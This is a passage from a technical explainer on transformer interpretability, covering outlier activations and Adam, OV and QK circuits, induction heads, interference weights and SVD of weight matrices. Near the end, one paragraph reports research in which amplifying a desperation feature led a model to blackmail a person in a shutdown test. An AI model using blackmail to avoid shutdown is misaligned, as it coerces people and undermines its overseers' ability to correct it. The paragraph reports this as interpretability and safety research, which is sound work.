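Rounding was another possible explanation. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model gains by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The rotation test described earlier essentially ruled this out for a finished model. Rounding could still have mattered for the gradients during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the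 layers.

In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and its transpose when writing to it. All layers therefore computed in the same basis, which differed from the stream's. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so the layers had no basis in common. Both models trained about as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

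In the shared-rotation model, the outliers had moved to the basis where its layers computed, and the activations in that basis were about as heavy-tailed as in the original model. In the model with independent rotations, the activations entering each layer had only slightly heavy tails, mainly in the early layers.

A model forced to work across unrelated bases did not perform worse, which was evidence against the idea that rounding made the standard basis useful. Large outliers appeared only where many layers stored their weights in the same basis. Elhage and colleagues thought the likely cause was Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, because it scales each stored weight's update separately, but they said they had not proved it.

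### Why Adam depends on the basis

Gradient descent replaces the weights w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is a small step size. If we rotate the weights by R and adjust the loss function to match, the gradient becomes Rg, and the new weights are Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg). Training follows the same path, only rotated. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of data, also has this property, called rotation equivariance.

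For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step both averages come from a single gradient, so every weight moves up or down by the learning rate η. If the gradient is (3, 1) and η is 0.1, Adam's first step is (−0.1, −0.1). Rotating the weights anticlockwise by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps by (−0.1, −0.1), which is (−0.14, 0) in the original coordinates and changes only the first weight. Gradient descent's step, measured in the original coordinates, is (−0.3, −0.1) with or without the rotation.

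Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, sorts optimizers by a closely related test. Gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo pass, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor fail. A version of Adam with one adaptive step size for all weights also passes, so the failure comes from scaling each coordinate separately rather than from adapting the step size. Ordinary Adam respects changes that only reorder coordinates or flip their signs, which is why a 90-degree turn would not have worked in the example above.

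Singh also trained pairs of transformers that started with different query and key weights but the same product W_QᵀW_K in every head, so both initially computed the same function. The two models in a pair stayed together under gradient descent. Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56% in Frobenius norm. With Adam, then, the choice of basis inside a head affected what the model learned. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) reports a similar effect in linear classifiers. After even a small rotation of the data, and for almost all angles, adaptive optimizers found a boundary further from the best possible one than gradient descent did.

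Transformers also train faster when Adam works in the usual basis than in a randomly rotated one. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) rotated the gradients before passing them to Adam and rotated its updates back. Randomly rotating all parameters together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and a small vision transformer by 96%. Rotating each layer separately slowed training less, and rotating only among the weights that feed a single output neuron didn't slow it at all. Aligning each layer with the singular directions of its gradient made training faster than usual. Maes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to squared gradients becoming more alike after a global rotation, which leaves Adam less to adapt to. In the version published at NeurIPS, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) conclude that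 existing theoretical assumptions don't explain the pattern, and suggest that the closeness of Adam's update to an orthogonal matrix may predict it better.

This is compatible with the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues, which trained normally. A global rotation of the parameters mixes weights from different neurons and layers, whereas rotating the residual stream mixes only its coordinates.

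### Training without Adam

Adam's dependence on the basis could make the stored coordinates special, but this doesn't explain why a few of them grow so large or prove that Adam is responsible. A more direct test is to train the same model with and without Adam. In a transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD and momentum (a running average of past gradients). SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so this comparison would take a lot of compute for a large model.

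Muon makes larger tests practical because it is rotation-equivariant and nearly as fast as Adam. It averages the gradient matrix over recent steps, then sets all the singular values of that average to about one while keeping its singular directions. Rotating the gradient rotates these directions, and therefore the update. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Besides changing the optimizer, they tried replacing the separate normalisation gains with a single scale, and adding one learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding.

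| Training setup | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon, including the embeddings | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and both other changes | 0.04 |

Making only one of the two other changes left an excess kurtosis of 67 in one case and 703 in the other, so Adam is not the only cause of outliers at this scale. Outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains but kept Adam, and smaller ones remained when Park and colleagues removed Adam, even from the embeddings, but kept the gains. Park and colleagues attribute this to outliers spreading through the network from wherever they form. The added matrices probably help because they separate the basis in which Adam trains the embeddings from the basis of the residual stream, much as the random rotations did for Elhage and colleagues. Kurtosis also stayed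 near zero when Park and colleagues trained the full setup on a trillion tokens.

Other methods also reduce outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* reports fewer outliers in models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with optimizers such as SOAP, which runs Adam in a basis computed from the gradients. *TWEO* instead attributes outliers to weight vectors that point along the same line, and adds a term to the loss that lowers the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20. This may be compatible with the Adam explanation, since the optimizer could produce such weights.

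A model trained with Muon can therefore still have outlier dimensions. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), developers who train with Muon typically still use Adam for embeddings and biases, and in Park and colleagues' runs that combination alone barely lowered kurtosis. Moonshot trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a Muon variant, but we would have to measure its activations to know whether it has outlier dimensions. Switching to Muon only for fine-tuning also seems to do little. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and about the same on two.

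### Unusual coordinates and meaningful ones

High kurtosis shows that some coordinates are statistically unusual, but it doesn't show that they represent features. For example, a coordinate that equals 20 on every token is an outlier but carries no information about the text.

Models can perform well without outliers. Before quantisation, Park and colleagues' outlier-free model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the model trained with Adam. Rounding the versions trained on a trillion tokens to four bits gave a perplexity of 46 for the outlier-free model and over 14,000 for the Adam model. QuaRot's rotations reduced these to 14.4 and 16.6 respectively, so most of the Adam model's increase in perplexity came from the basis in which its numbers were rounded. Deleting the outlier coordinates of a model trained with Adam may still be unsafe, since its later layers may have learned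 to rely on them.

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token or on punctuation, a pattern called an attention sink, which lets them add almost nothing to the residual stream. Some researchers had argued that sinks cause extreme activations, but Park and colleagues found that sinks persisted in their outlier-free model. The large values in its queries and keys were spread over many coordinates instead of being concentrated in a few, as they were in the Adam model. Someone who studied only the Adam model's outlier coordinates could easily conclude that sinks depend on them, when they are only one way of implementing a sink.

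*S2D* (2026) makes a similar distinction for weights, arguing that the main singular directions of a weight matrix carry meaning, while their extreme singular values are mostly artefacts of optimization.

Coordinates can become meaningful when the architecture privileges them. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) used gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation to train small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. Their activation functions acted along chosen directions that seldom coincided with the standard axes. After training, activations clustered around the chosen directions rather than the standard axes, and some directions responded to a single human-recognisable category. So activations can align with a privileged basis without Adam. In a transformer, this result applies more directly to MLP neurons than to the residual stream, because no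 activation function acts on the stream's coordinates.

### Directions defined by the predicted token

Outlier dimensions exist only in the stored coordinates, and rotating the model removes them. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, proposes a kind of privilege that would survive rotation. It is defined relative to the row of W_U for the token the model predicts, so the reference direction changes whenever the prediction does. Rotating the model does not change the angles between this row and the activations.

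Guda measured the angle between this prediction direction and the principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most from prompt to prompt. Outlier coordinates with nearly constant values contribute little to these axes because they add length to the activations but little variation. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the average angle over all layers was 83.8 degrees for short questions with fixed answers, 86.7 for story openings, and 85.8 for a mixture that included code, mathematics and several languages. Guda takes these nearly right angles as a sign that most of the variation interferes little with the prediction.

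But random directions in a large space are also nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, so a typical random pair is within about 0.9 degrees of perpendicular. Angles of 84 and 87 degrees have cosines of about 0.10 and 0.05, which are roughly 6.7 and 3.3 standard deviations from zero. If Guda's figures are angles to single axes, the prediction direction is closer to those axes than a random direction would typically be.

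The baseline changes if the angle is measured to the whole subspace spanned by several axes. A random direction has a cosine of about √(k/d) with a k-dimensional subspace, which gives 87.2 degrees for 10 axes and 83.7 degrees for 50. Guda's averages would then be about what we would expect by chance. Under either reading, they don't show that models push variation away from the prediction.

At the last layer, however, the angle for the short questions falls to about 73 degrees. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would need a subspace of about 350 axes to come that close, and the set's 224 prompts are too few to define 350 axes. So the prediction direction lines up with some of the main variation there, as one would expect when prompts differ in whether the answer is "Yes" or "No".

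Guda's evidence also includes interventions. The method removes the prediction direction from each activation and ranks the remaining directions by variance. Guda then applied a fixed random rotation within a chosen subspace at every generation step, about 70% of the way through the network. Rotating the 12 dimensions with the most variance changed the first generated token in 64% of prompts, and rotating the next 16 changed it in 28%. On average, the output first differed from the original after 1.2 tokens for the top 12 dimensions, 5.6 for the next 16, and 22.9 for 12 random dimensions. Rotating the top 12 also often changed the kind of response, for example from continuing a story to commenting on it.

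These results show that high-variance directions matter to the output, but not that the prediction direction organises them. Both subspaces are perpendicular to the prediction direction by construction, and they differ in variance. If the prediction direction is 84 degrees from a principal axis, removing it takes away only about 1% of that axis's squared length, so an ordinary ranking by variance might select nearly the same subspaces. Guda compared the two rankings on a different measure, how much more tightly activations cluster in the high-variance subspaces than in the rest. The ordinary ranking reproduced 80% of that difference on the short questions but only 46% on the mixed prompts. Guda acknowledges not having tested whether another token's direction would work as well as the predicted token's.

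## Multiplying weight matrices to see what a model's parts do to each other

A single weight matrix is hard to interpret when its input or output space has no privileged basis. For example, each entry of an attention head's value matrix W_V connects a residual stream coordinate to a value coordinate, and neither coordinate has a meaning of its own. Tokens and MLP neurons do have privileged bases. If we multiply the weight matrices along a path that starts and ends at tokens or neurons, each entry of the product connects a token or neuron at one end to a token or neuron at the other, and the product doesn't depend on the arbitrary bases in between.

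Consider a toy model with three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "the", a two-dimensional residual stream, and one attention head whose values are single numbers:

```
W_E = | 1  0  -1 |      W_V = | 1  -1 |      W_O = |  1 |      W_U = |  1   0 |
      | 0  1  -1 |                                 | -1 |            |  0   1 |

| -1  -1 |
```

The product W_U W_O W_V W_E has one column for each token the head can attend to and one row for each token the model can predict.

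| Change in the logit of | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "dog" | Attending to "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "dog" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A head that puts all its attention on "cat" raises the logit of "cat" by 1 and lowers the logit of "dog" by 1. This would be hard to guess from W_V alone.

### The OV and QK matrices

Let A_ij be the attention weight that position i gives to position j. Since W_O is linear, we can apply it to each value vector W_V x_j before averaging, so the head's output at position i is

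Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j.

We can regroup the attention score in a similar way:

(W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) x_j.

An attention head's four weight matrices affect the model only through two products, the OV matrix W_OV = W_O W_V and the QK matrix W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it moves from them. In GPT-2 Small, both are 768 × 768 with rank at most 64. Model code doesn't normally compute these products, because multiplying a vector by W_OV takes six times as many multiplications as multiplying it by W_V and then W_O.

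### Expanding a one-layer model into paths

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues used these products to rewrite a whole one-layer transformer with no MLP. Write t_i for the list that has a 1 in the place of the token at position i and zeros elsewhere. If we leave out position information and layer norm, the residual stream starts as W_E t_i, each head h adds its output, and W_U turns the sum into logits. Multiplying out the brackets gives

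```
logits at i  =  W_U W_E t_i  +  Σ_h Σ_j  A_ij(h) · W_U W_OV(h) W_E t_j
```

The first term is the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding. It depends only on the current token, so it can at best predict which token tends to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term is a path through one head. In the matrix W_U W_OV W_E, the entry in row c and column a is how much the head raises the logit of token c when it attends fully to token a. A second token-to-token matrix, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, contains the attention score between each possible current token and each possible earlier one.

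Together, the two matrices describe patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token a is followed by any amount of text, then the current token b and a predicted token c. Large entries often reflect how the tokenizer splits words. For instance, " Ralph" with a leading space may be one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

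The same matrices explain some of the model's mistakes. If one head uses an earlier "keep" to predict both "in mind" and "at bay", it must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely. The current token, "in" or "at", affects only how much the head attends to "keep", and attending to "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely in either case.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token-to-token matrix has 50,000² = 2.5 billion entries. A layer with 12 heads has 24 such matrices, or 60 billion entries. One can store them compactly, since W_U W_O and W_V W_E together contain only 6.4 million numbers for a 64-dimensional head, but a person still can't read the full table. Elhage and colleagues therefore searched for the largest entries and looked for numbers that summarise a whole matrix.

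### Eigenvalues and copying

An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. When M is W_U W_OV W_E, v is a weighted mix of tokens and Mv is a list of changes to their logits. A positive eigenvalue means attending to the mix raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions, which is a kind of copying.

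In the toy model, (1, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, and the other two eigenvalues are zero. The eigenvector's entries for "cat" and "dog" have opposite signs, and attending to either word raises its own logit and lowers the other's. In a real model, the two signs might separate singular words from plural ones.

A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex, which corresponds to rotation as well as stretching. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model had mostly positive eigenvalues and seemed to be copying, which agreed with their inspection of the matrices by hand. They also saw heads that attended mainly to the current token and whose W_OV had large negative eigenvalues. These heads may delete information from the residual stream by writing its negative.

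However, a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make a token less likely to be copied:

```
M = | -1   3 |
    | -2   4 |
```

M sends (3, 2) to itself and (1, 1) to (2, 2), so its eigenvalues are 1 and 2. But its first column is (−1, −2), so attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. This is possible because the two eigenvectors are only about 11 degrees apart. In terms of them, (1, 0) = (3, 2) − 2 × (1, 1). M doubles the part we subtract and leaves (3, 2) unchanged, which gives (3, 2) − (4, 4) = (−1, −2).

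If the eigenvectors are perpendicular and the eigenvalues are positive, no token can lower its own logit, because each token's effect on its own logit is a sum of eigenvalues multiplied by squares. In general, positive eigenvalues only guarantee that the average effect is positive, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3. Elhage and colleagues gave a similar warning and also checked the diagonal directly. It was strongly positive, as copying would require.

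### Virtual weights and composition scores

The same multiplication can relate components in different layers. If W_out belongs to one MLP and W_in to a later one, the product W_in W_out is a matrix of weights between their neurons, called "virtual" because the model doesn't store them. Each entry is the dot product of a later neuron's reading row and an earlier neuron's writing column, so it measures how strongly the earlier neuron affects the later one directly through the residual stream. Virtual weights leave out any effect that passes through other components.

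For two attention heads, the ends of the product are residual stream coordinates, so its individual entries aren't meaningful. Its overall size is more useful. An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, each with its own product:

| Type | What the earlier head affects | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the later head's queries | W_QK(later)ᵀ W_OV(earlier) |
| K-composition | the later head's keys | W_QK(later) W_OV(earlier) |
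| V-composition | the later head's values | W_OV(later) W_OV(earlier) |

If A is the earlier head's OV matrix and B is the matrix from the later head, the composition score is

‖BA‖ / (‖B‖ ‖A‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. If A writes only one direction and B reads only one, the score is the cosine of the angle between those directions, ignoring its sign. For example, a head that writes (1, 1) and a head that reads (1, 0) have a score of about 0.71. Unrelated matrices don't score zero. If their directions are random, the score is typically about 1/√d, or 0.036 in a 768-dimensional stream, and Elhage and colleagues subtract the amount expected by chance.

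### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues computed these scores for a two-layer attention-only model. Most pairs of heads scored low, but several second-layer heads had high K-composition scores with one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads were induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before.

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Potter" and later "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The model can predict "Potter" in three steps:

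1. At the first "Potter", the previous-token head attends to "Mrs" and writes information about it into the stream at "Potter".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head forms a query from "Mrs". Its key at "Potter" contains the information about "Mrs" from the first step, so the two match and the head attends to "Potter".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "Potter", which raises its logit.

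If this explanation is right, two matrix products should have mostly positive eigenvalues. The first is W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV(previous) W_E, because it should give high scores when the current token matches the token before the attended position. The second is W_U W_OV W_E for the induction head, because the head copies. All the induction heads passed both tests. The result isn't circular, because a high composition score shows only that a product is large and doesn't determine the signs of its eigenvalues.

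The heads also worked on random sequences of tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which words follow each other are no help.

In V-composition, unlike the other two types, two heads in sequence move information like a single "virtual" head when the attention weights are held fixed. The virtual head's OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues removed all such paths from the two-layer model at once and found that the paths contributed little to its predictions.

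The original diagram of composition scores contained the Frobenius norm error described earlier. For K-composition, the code moved W_Qᵀ from the left of the product to the right. The resulting score was large only if the earlier head read the same directions as the later head's query and moved that information to directions that the later head's key read. An induction head needs this match, so the error made induction stand out and hid other connections.

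In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head was still important, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens. The model therefore used a more complicated form of induction than the original diagram showed.

### Composition scores in larger models

Composition scores have been less informative in models that also have MLPs. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that pairs of GPT-2 Small heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs, although splitting the matrices into their singular directions made the interactions much clearer.

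Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the score depends too much on the few directions that a matrix stretches most. They also find that simplifying the weights before analysis can change the score substantially. Their alternative, the projection kernel, does not depend on the size of the weights and measures only the overlap between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace another reads from. The kernel equals k if the two subspaces share k perpendicular directions and are otherwise perpendicular. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, its average is 64²/768, or about 5.3 out of a possible 64.

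They compared the measures on heads that earlier researchers had identified in GPT-2 Small, mostly by studying sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Mary". They ranked all pairs of heads in different layers and checked how high the 36 identified heads appeared. They scored this by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Because 36 of the 144 heads count as correct, a random ranking should score roughly 0.25.

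| Connection | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| To queries | 0.227 | 0.446 |
| To keys | 0.352 | 0.451 |
| To values | 0.215 | 0.289 |
| Average | 0.265 | 0.395 |

On average, the composition score did little better than chance. It clearly beat chance only for keys, the type of connection that had revealed induction heads. The projection kernel also had a higher average than the composition score in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. These tests judge a measure by how well it finds heads that researchers already know about, so a low result could partly reflect real connections that nobody has identified yet. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

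### What the products leave out

The expansion into paths treats attention weights as fixed numbers, but the model computes them from the text. Softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so a skip-trigram's effect depends on the other tokens the head can attend to. Suppose "cat" has a score of 2 and all other tokens have much lower scores, so the head attends almost entirely to "cat". If the text also contains a token with a score of 12 from which the head moves no information, the weight on "cat" falls to about 0.00005 and the head does almost nothing. The entries for "cat" in both token-to-token matrices are the same in the two cases. A one-layer model can therefore compute functions that no sum of separate skip-trigrams can, and we can't tell what effect an entry has without knowing which tokens appear together.

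The number of paths also grows quickly with depth. In an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any one head in each layer or skip the layer. This gives 13 paths for one layer, 169 for two, and about 23 trillion for 12.

We can't multiply straight through an MLP because it is nonlinear, but we can multiply the matrices before its neurons and the matrices after them separately. In a one-layer model, W_in W_E shows how strongly each token directly excites each neuron, W_in W_OV W_E shows the same for tokens that a head attends to, and W_U W_out shows how each neuron affects the logits. These matrices are useful only if we know what the neurons represent. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found most neurons hard to interpret, though some near the start of the model responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

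### Interference weights

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now usually replace them with learned features, such as those from sparse autoencoders, and compute virtual weights between the features. This creates another problem, because there are far more features than dimensions in the residual stream.

In the toy model, a 3 × 3 matrix that connects each token only to itself has rank three, but a product that passes through the two-dimensional stream has rank at most two. If every token connects to itself, some off-diagonal entries must therefore be nonzero, whether or not those connections help the model. For example, the direct path W_U W_E has an entry of −1 between "cat" and "the". Virtual weights that do nothing useful, or make predictions worse, are called interference weights.

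Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these weights in small networks where they knew which connections should exist. When they trained two copies of a network with different random seeds, the useful weights were large in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic network, which represented 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so keeping only the large weights would not have separated the two.

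In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same problem in a language model trained on real text. Their model had one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It had no normalisation, so its paths were exact matrix products. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 learned features and kept the resulting error as a separate term. They then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

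They measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when one removes it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness estimates how much removing it changes the predicted probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that connects a source with activation s to a token with predicted probability p, the effectiveness is

½ w² × the average of s² p(1 − p).

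If s is 1, a virtual weight of 3 to a token with probability one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, about 18,000 times as much. A large virtual weight therefore has almost no effect if other parts of the model make its target very unlikely.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" was to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight was harmful, but its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved "utions" far down the list and put "T" and "E" at the top.

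The largest weights were sometimes helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were to pieces of Chinese characters. But for a feature that detected new lines in computer code, the largest positive input weights came from position numbers and were almost useless for working out when the feature was active. A second set of position weights, which passed through attention, nearly cancelled them.

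Most of the virtual weights had little effect on the model's predictions. Removing the least effective 70% increased the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.38, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Even so, removing interference did not leave a model a person could read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these had effects too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That would still be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. They think the best way forward is to find a better basis, since the same model can need many connections in one basis and few in another.

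### Predicting which features steer a model

Virtual weights may still help researchers understand individual features. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether a feature's connections to later features help predict its effect on the model's behaviour. They ranked these connections by TWERA, a measure that adjusts each virtual weight for the two features' joint activity on real text, so that connections between features that rarely or never interact rank lower.

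They began with two features that seemed to represent green. Both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, and both directly raised the logits of green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second did not. The later features connected to the second mostly concerned colour codes used in programming. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

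For a broader test, they collected 10 groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely suppressing each one was to change the answer. The score is 0 if the correct feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, so random guessing averages 0.5.

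| Information given about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes most | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the improvement from 0.446 to 0.355 would move the correct feature's average rank from about 2.8 to 2.4. The gain is modest and comes from only 10 groups, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary.

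The researchers also applied the method to several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that led the model to choose blackmail when strengthened, in a test where an AI system learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible.

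## Singular value decomposition of weight matrices

Singular value decomposition (SVD) takes a single weight matrix and returns directions ordered by how strongly the matrix acts on them. It needs no data or training, unlike computing virtual weights between learned features, which first requires training those features on a large collection of activations.

### Reading, scaling and writing

The SVD expresses a matrix M as a sum of terms:

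M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first term multiplies the dot product of the input and v₁ by σ₁, then writes u₁ scaled by the result. The other terms do the same with their own directions and singular values. The read directions v₁, v₂, … are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the write directions u₁, u₂, …. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are ordered from largest to smallest. Every matrix has an SVD, with as many nonzero terms as its rank. Textbooks call the v's right singular vectors and the u's left singular vectors, but in papers that use row vectors, the left singular vectors are the read directions and the right singular vectors are the write directions.

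You can find the SVD of a small matrix by hand by starting with MᵀM. Because the write directions are perpendicular, they cancel out of this product, which equals σ₁²v₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂²v₂v₂ᵀ + …. The read directions are therefore eigenvectors of MᵀM, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values.

```
M = | 3  0 |        MᵀM = | 25  20 |
    | 4  5 |              | 20  25 |
```

MᵀM sends (1, 1) to (45, 45) and (1, −1) to (5, −5). The singular values are thus √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24, and the read directions, scaled to length one, are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). M itself sends (1, 1) to (3, 9) and (1, −1) to (3, −1). Scaled to length one, these outputs give the write directions (0.32, 0.95) and (0.95, −0.32). The two terms add up to M:

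```
| 3  0 |  =  | 1.5  1.5 |  +  |  1.5  -1.5 |
| 4  5 |     | 4.5  4.5 |     | -0.5   0.5 |
```

The squared singular values, 45 and 5, add up to 50, the sum of M's squared entries, so the first term accounts for 90% of that sum. No other rank-one matrix is closer to M than the first term, and the sum of the first k terms is the best rank-k approximation. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares this to finding the best basis for reconstructing an image from a few pieces.

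M's eigenvectors differ from its singular vectors. M sends (1, −2) to three times itself and (0, 1) to five times itself, and the lines through these vectors are only about 27 degrees apart. A map keeps each eigenvector on the same line, so only a map from a space to itself can have eigenvectors. GPT-2 Small's W_in maps 768 dimensions to 3,072, so it has no eigenvectors, but it does have an SVD with up to 768 terms. An attention head's OV matrix has both eigenvectors and an SVD. Its eigenvalues help show whether the head copies, while its singular vectors show which directions it reads from and writes to, which may be unrelated.

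### From a matrix to a list of words

A singular vector in the residual stream is a list of hundreds of numbers, which nobody can read directly. The usual way to interpret one is to find the tokens it would promote:

1. Fold the normalisation gains into the weights. For an attention head, multiply W_O by W_V, because the singular values of W_V alone depend on the arbitrary basis of the head's values.
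2. Compute the SVD.
3. Keep the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. For W_OV and W_out these are the write directions, and for W_in they are the read directions.
4. Multiply each one by the unembedding W_U, which gives one number per token, and list the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers.

In the toy model with the tokens "cat", "dog" and "the", W_OV has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its SVD has one nonzero term, with singular value 2 and (0.71, −0.71) as both the read and the write direction. Multiplying the write direction by W_U gives 0.71 for "cat", −0.71 for "dog" and 0 for "the". Flipping the signs of both directions leaves the term unchanged, so software could also return a version with "dog" at the top. Readers should therefore look at both the highest and the lowest scoring tokens in every list.

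In gated MLPs, as described earlier, the sizes of W_out's columns are partly arbitrary. If the matrix M above were such a W_out, halving its second column and doubling the matching linear reading would rotate the main write direction by 12 degrees without changing the function the MLP computes.

Beren Millidge and Sid Black introduced this way of reading language models in 2022, working mostly with GPT-2 Medium. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) had applied SVD to the weights of image networks a few months earlier.

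In a typical OV matrix from a late layer, Millidge and Black found that the directions covered different aspects of one broad topic. One head had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another had a direction with fire words at one end and ice words at the other. The first direction usually only separated very common tokens from very rare ones. Davis Brown reports something similar in the image networks. In one network, the first direction tended to respond to a texture like fur, which many kinds of image share. Some heads gave no clear topics, and the method worked much less well on QK matrices. Random matrices produced no meaningful lists.

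For the MLPs, Millidge and Black labelled the first 40 read directions of every W_in by hand, 960 in total. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth, and in the first few layers most token lists made no sense. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions in three sizes of GPT-2. It found a theme in about 70–80% of them, and the share rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. These percentages are rough because GPT-3 sometimes invented themes. In the hand labels, directions further down the ranking were less interpretable, but GPT-3's labels did not show this decline.

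A list with a clear theme doesn't prove that the model computes with that direction. Long before transformers, information retrieval researchers took the SVD of tables that counted how often each word appeared in each document, and also got directions with recognisable topics. Any matrix that reflects which words appear in similar texts can have such directions.

Millidge and Black also tested the directions by removing them. On a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", subtracting the term for fire from one head lowered that word's probability much more than subtracting other terms did. But removing one term from one layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because other layers had similar effects.

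Interpreting the lists also requires assuming that the layers between the direction and the unembedding don't change its effect in important ways. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They added singular directions from blocks of W_out to the residual stream and compared the actual change in the logits with the change predicted using W_U. The average rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in most of the late layers, and about 0.91 in the last. An early layer that gives meaningless lists may therefore still have structured weights that projecting through W_U doesn't reveal.

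### How singular directions can mislead

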